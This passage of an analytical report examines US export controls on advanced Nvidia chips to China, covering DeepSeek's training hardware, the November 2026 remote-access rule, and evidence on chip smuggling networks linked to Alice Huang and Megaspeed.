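Fortune's account of V4 is harder to fit in. It reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. If DeepSeek had trained all of V4 that way, the FT's story about R2 would have been out of date within a year, and the American official would have been wrong. Several later reports suggest that it hadn't:

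- In June 2026 a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for V4's post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from the main body of data. The Shenzhen government publicised this as an achievement, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. In the South China Morning Post, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.
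- Liang told investors in 2026 that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, and that Huawei might start delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter. This comes from two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.
- In July a transcript that people widely attributed to Liang went viral in China. According to Chinese media, it had him describing a reliance on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg couldn't vouch for the transcript, but its sources said that DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, as Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, recount.

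DeepSeek may have used Ascend chips for part of V4's training, and Fortune may have read too much into the model's support for inference on Ascend. Most of the training very likely ran on Nvidia chips.

### Washington closes the gap

The offshore route lasted about a year after Wu and her colleagues described it. In early November 2026, Chinese companies began trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they worried that a spying scandal at Nvidia would push Washington to restrict access. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to reserve capacity, and smaller developers considered approaching the big rental companies in south-east Asia, according to three people cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026).

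On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security made public a new rule, which took effect three days later. News reports described it as barring overseas data centres from giving Chinese clients significant computing power without a licence. The bureau's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms this but applies the restriction to the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving companies headquartered in China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs one. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

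Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they face future restrictions on the chips they can buy. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, although American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, which BIS had never enforced.

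Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing power at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A cluster of that size would need around five months to repeat V3's training run if its chips worked as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, and today's leading models need far more computing than V3 did. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a Chinese company could not avoid the threshold by renting smaller amounts in several places and linking them. The threshold restricts training more than inference, because separate clusters are fine for inference but nearly useless for training one large model.

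The licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance can presumably keep using overseas chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but it can't count on them to train Doubao.

The rule has also reopened the question of whether the earlier leases were legal. According to Wiley Rein, nothing barred them before November 2026. But Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable" assertions in its text about the legal status of past arrangements, which suggests some data centre operators may have faced more legal risk than the one who spoke to the FT believed.

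Chinese companies reacted publicly within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November that a future version of Hunyuan, the company's main model, could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced chips, which "sets everyone back in China". The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back*, published in The Straits Times, that bankers also paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

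These reactions are the best support so far for the FT's story of a year earlier. Executives don't lightly tell investors that their next model may be late, though they sometimes blame regulators for delays they would have had anyway. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the new rule, IFP had projected that this overseas supply would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

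### Back to Huawei

If companies lose that capacity, they will have to do more of their training in China, and the question DeepSeek faced in 2025 will become pressing for all of them. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the FT that year that Huawei was having "growing pains" but would get over them.

Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Huawei makes one version of the 950 mainly for inference and another mainly for training. In September 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in an interview that the systems for training were still in testing (芯智讯, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026, in Chinese). Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors,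 which it says can work like a single computer. If the cluster performs as described, it would address the slow links that the FT's sources complained about.

Supply may be the harder problem. Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues quote, says SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is already working at 98 per cent of capacity. He says DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from those companies, their rivals.

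## What contracts and company filings showed about restricted chips

Some Chinese buyers get smuggled chips instead of waiting for approval or renting chips abroad. This trade leaves records, because distributors sign sales contracts, companies register their directors and owners, and a data centre that borrows against its servers has to describe them to the lender. Wu and her colleagues used contracts, company filings and unnamed sources for investigations in July 2025 and November 2026.

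### A billion dollars in three months

On 24 July 2025 the FT reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened export controls that April. The reporters examined company filings and dozens of sales contracts, and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Singh writes in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* that several distributors started selling B200s in May to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI developers. Distributors also sold H100s and H200s, but the B200 was the most widely available.

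The B200's prominence makes the story more convincing, because exporting one to China without an American licence has always been illegal. An H800 in a Chinese data centre, by contrast, may date from the months when Nvidia could sell it there. If the B200s in the contracts were in China, someone broke the rules to get them there, though a sales contract between two Chinese companies doesn't show who or how.

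Nvidia earned about $4.3 billion from China and Hong Kong in an average quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, so $1 billion in smuggled goods equals about 23% of that. This probably overstates the smugglers' share of chips, since their prices include a large markup and often a whole server. Business Today's *Over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China* (2025) gives a price of up to $500,000 for a ready-built rack of B200s. At that price, $1 billion would buy 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips if each rack held eight. ByteDance and Tencent together received about 20,000 H200s, a weaker chip, in the summer of 2026, with permission from both governments. Smugglers may therefore have supplied advanced chips on a similar scale for a few months in 2025.

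### Why the contracts can't give the size of the trade

The $1 billion figure is an estimate based on contracts the FT reviewed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The reporters could count only the deals they had documents for, and nobody knows what fraction of all deals those were. One Shanghai distributor reportedly handled nearly $400 million of B200 systems. If the FT had missed that company, its total might have been closer to $600 million, and if it had found another as large, the total might have been closer to $1.4 billion.

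Even the FT's "at least" figure depends on assumptions. A signed contract proves that two companies agreed on a sale, but not that the chips arrived. Distributors also sell to one another, so the same server can appear in two contracts. The FT may well have checked for both problems with its sources, but readers can't verify the figure without the contracts.

Other investigators, using different sources, have found very different amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In South-east Asian trade data, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over roughly three years. The group says its totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only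 chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

American prosecutors have found much more. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The following March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China, as The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* recounts. The charges are unproven, and the schemes cover different periods from the FT's figure, but they make a total of $1 billion in three months look believable. C4ADS's small totals are weak evidence against that figure, because smugglers have good reason to keep chip names such as "B200" off customs forms.

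Nvidia told the FT that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia services only authorised products (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). The FT did not accuse Nvidia of involvement, nor did it accuse the server makers whose logos appeared on racks that sellers advertised on Chinese social media. Supermicro and ASUS said they didn't know how the sellers had got their products.

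Nvidia is right, in the second half of its reply, that a smuggled server is harder to repair and a cluster of them is riskier to run. Those are reasons not to want smuggled chips, but customers were paying well above the American price for them.

### Higher prices and fewer approved buyers

By late June 2026, the FT was reporting record black-market prices in China. The price of a DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell chips, had risen from around 4 million yuan to over 8 million ($1.1 million) in six months, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. The RTX Pro 6000, the full version of the workstation card that Nvidia weakened for China, had risen from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Traders told the FT that supplies had dwindled since Washington stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had also tightened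 their controls.

The doubling in price doesn't by itself show whether fewer servers were arriving or more people wanted them. Telling the two apart would require sales figures, which no one outside the trade has. The traders' explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but demand may also have risen. Beijing had blocked H200 imports in January, early in the same six months, and companies that had expected to buy those chips legally may have turned to the black market. Traders also have an interest in saying that stock is scarce.

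Smugglers can take in more money after a crackdown even if they sell fewer servers, because the price can rise. If they sold 1,000 servers at 4 million yuan each before a crackdown and 700 at 8 million after it, China would receive 30 per cent fewer servers, but the smugglers' revenue would rise by 40 per cent. The extra money gives people a reason to try new routes, so a crackdown that works at first may need to keep getting stricter.

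In July an FT story with Wu on the byline reported that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Reuters' summary. Three people familiar with the matter said that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of companies that passed tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff had begun visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing the people who would use the chips, with oversight from the US Commerce Department. Many of the companies that failed were neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Companies that failed could change their practices and reapply.

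Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, and the FT didn't say how many companies were left on the list. Losing half its customers in the region would not necessarily halve Nvidia's sales there. If the excluded neoclouds were mostly small, the remaining buyers may have bought nearly all the chips. The Next Web points out that an honest operator in Malaysia could lose its supply because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and that Nvidia hasn't published its criteria for getting back on the list.

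Still, the list is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's position a year earlier that it saw no sign of diversion. If that were still the case, Nvidia would have had little reason to turn away so many paying customers, apart from the pressure from Washington that the FT reports.

### The companies around Alice Huang

American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story.

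On 21 November 2026 Wu and Haohsiang Ko published an investigation into the companies around Huang, based on conversations with more than a dozen people and connections traced through hundreds of corporate filings. They described a network of cloud companies, online gaming tycoons, alleged Cambodian criminals and hundreds of shell companies between Nvidia and users of its chips in China. Together these enterprises made billions of dollars, "without necessarily being aware of the full picture", according to The Business Times' *Alice Huang's links to the chip underworld* (2026). In general, some companies in such a trade have permission to buy chips, others look like acceptable customers, and others move the hardware and the money.

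The FT's account starts with Inspur, once one of Nvidia's largest partners for building servers in China. In March 2023, the United States put Inspur on its entity list, a trade blacklist, for allegedly helping the Chinese military. Inspur's partly owned American subsidiary, since renamed Aivres, wasn't on the list and kept doing business with Nvidia. Anyone can check those facts, but the rest of the account comes from the FT's sources. One person with direct knowledge said people inside Nvidia had questioned whether Aivres should qualify as a partner, but Nvidia concluded that it met all the compliance requirements. Several others said some of Inspur's Chinese customers had turned to Century Huatong, a gaming group that invests in data centres, for a new supply of chips (C-Level Folha's *Alice Huang, caso de ex-CEO da Nvidia, conectava empresas* (2026)).

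The filings establish who owned and ran each company, but the claim that these companies worked together to supply China rests much more on people's accounts. Companies that do nothing wrong often share a director or address, and connections through hundreds of companies are easy to find if one looks long enough.

The trade data also don't show whether the chips went on to China. They point to $4.6 billion of imports by a Malaysian subsidiary, according to Radar Digital's summary of the investigation. C4ADS had published the same total for Megaspeed in September, so the two figures probably come from the same customs records and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The total covers chips that arrived in South-east Asia, and some or all of them could have stayed there and served Chinese customers by remote access, which many data centres offered legally at the time.

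The FT also connected the supply chain to a suspect whom American authorities link to Prince Group, an alleged Cambodian criminal enterprise. This connection is the hardest part of the story to assess because it depends on the FT's tracing of the network and on allegations the authorities have made in a separate case.

### Serial numbers in loan filings

The New York Times had published its own investigation the day before. According to *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026), the newspaper used corporate documents to trace $3.6 billion of Chinese state money to companies with ties to Huang's family, and connected some of those companies to suppliers of the Chinese military. A few days later, *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. These findings support the FT's picture of a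 large group of related companies and would matter a good deal to an official deciding whether to trust Megaspeed. But Chinese state funds invest in many data centres, so the money is not evidence that anyone smuggled chips.

Better evidence came from a Chinese central bank registry of equipment that companies have used to secure loans. Reuters found that companies with ties to Huang's family and associates had listed as much as $270 million of AI servers and modules there, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). The records did not show that the machines contained restricted chips, or when and how they had entered China. One entry described 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 970 trillion calculations a second for each chip. That is close to the advertised speed of an H100, but also of the once-legal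 H800.

Bloomberg reported on 27 November that a Chinese company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. A serial number in the lender's filings identified the rack. The company had installed it in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, and a second company had described a GB200 server at the same site. Both products use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300 rack holds 72 of them and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle (The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)).

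The New York Times then used the same method more widely, matching serial numbers from hundreds of pages of loan filings with records on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the Times identified nearly 400 servers at three companies with ties to Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. Many of the filings dated from before Trump allowed sales of the H200, so his approval doesn't explain how the companies got those servers.

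This is the strongest public evidence that restricted chips reached companies linked to Alice Huang, because a borrower has little reason to invent a server serial number that a lender has good reason to check. It also makes The Information's report that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells somewhat more plausible, though none of these servers is known to be connected to DeepSeek.

The filings don't show that Megaspeed supplied the servers. Such machines often pass through several middlemen, and the filings describe only where they ended up. Adding the Reuters and New York Times findings together could also count some equipment twice, because both drew on the same registry.

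### Allegations and denials

American officials allege far more than the documents prove. *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026) reports their claim that the network diverted about 240,000 restricted chips, worth roughly $7.5 billion, into China. At eight chips each, the 400 servers would hold about 3,200, just over 1 per cent of that number. The alleged value is also well above the $4.6 billion in the trade data. The officials have not published their evidence. They may have customs records, intercepted messages or witnesses that reporters haven't seen, or they may be counting chips that never left South-east Asia.

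Some officials also suspect that Alice Huang spied for China, and The New York Times reports that US intelligence concluded she had passed information to China's Ministry of State Security. The contracts, trade data and loan filings contain no evidence for or against this. As of 22 November, no one had reported charges against her.

The people and companies involved have denied different things:

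- Beijing calls the spying allegation a "smear".
- Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left the company in August 2025.
- Supermicro says it did no business with the companies that ended up with its servers. Gigabyte says it is looking into the matter.
- Jensen Huang told Congress on 1 December that Nvidia had obeyed the export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

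Jensen Huang's statement concerns what Nvidia believed about its direct customers, so it could be true even if every server in the loan filings came from a smuggler. Whether Nvidia should have known more is a harder question for the company. It normally asks end customers for several years of corporate records, according to C-Level Folha, yet it gave Megaspeed some form of approval within four days.

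Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November over disclosures that included a relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him on 23 November at President Trump's urging (The Straits Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*, 2026). Citing the attorney general, Trump said officials had no sign that Jensen Huang had broken the law, but he called on Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export compliance (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed the same day.

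On 30 November Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are. Until then it had relied mostly on checking customers before a sale, which reveals little about where a server goes after two or three resales.
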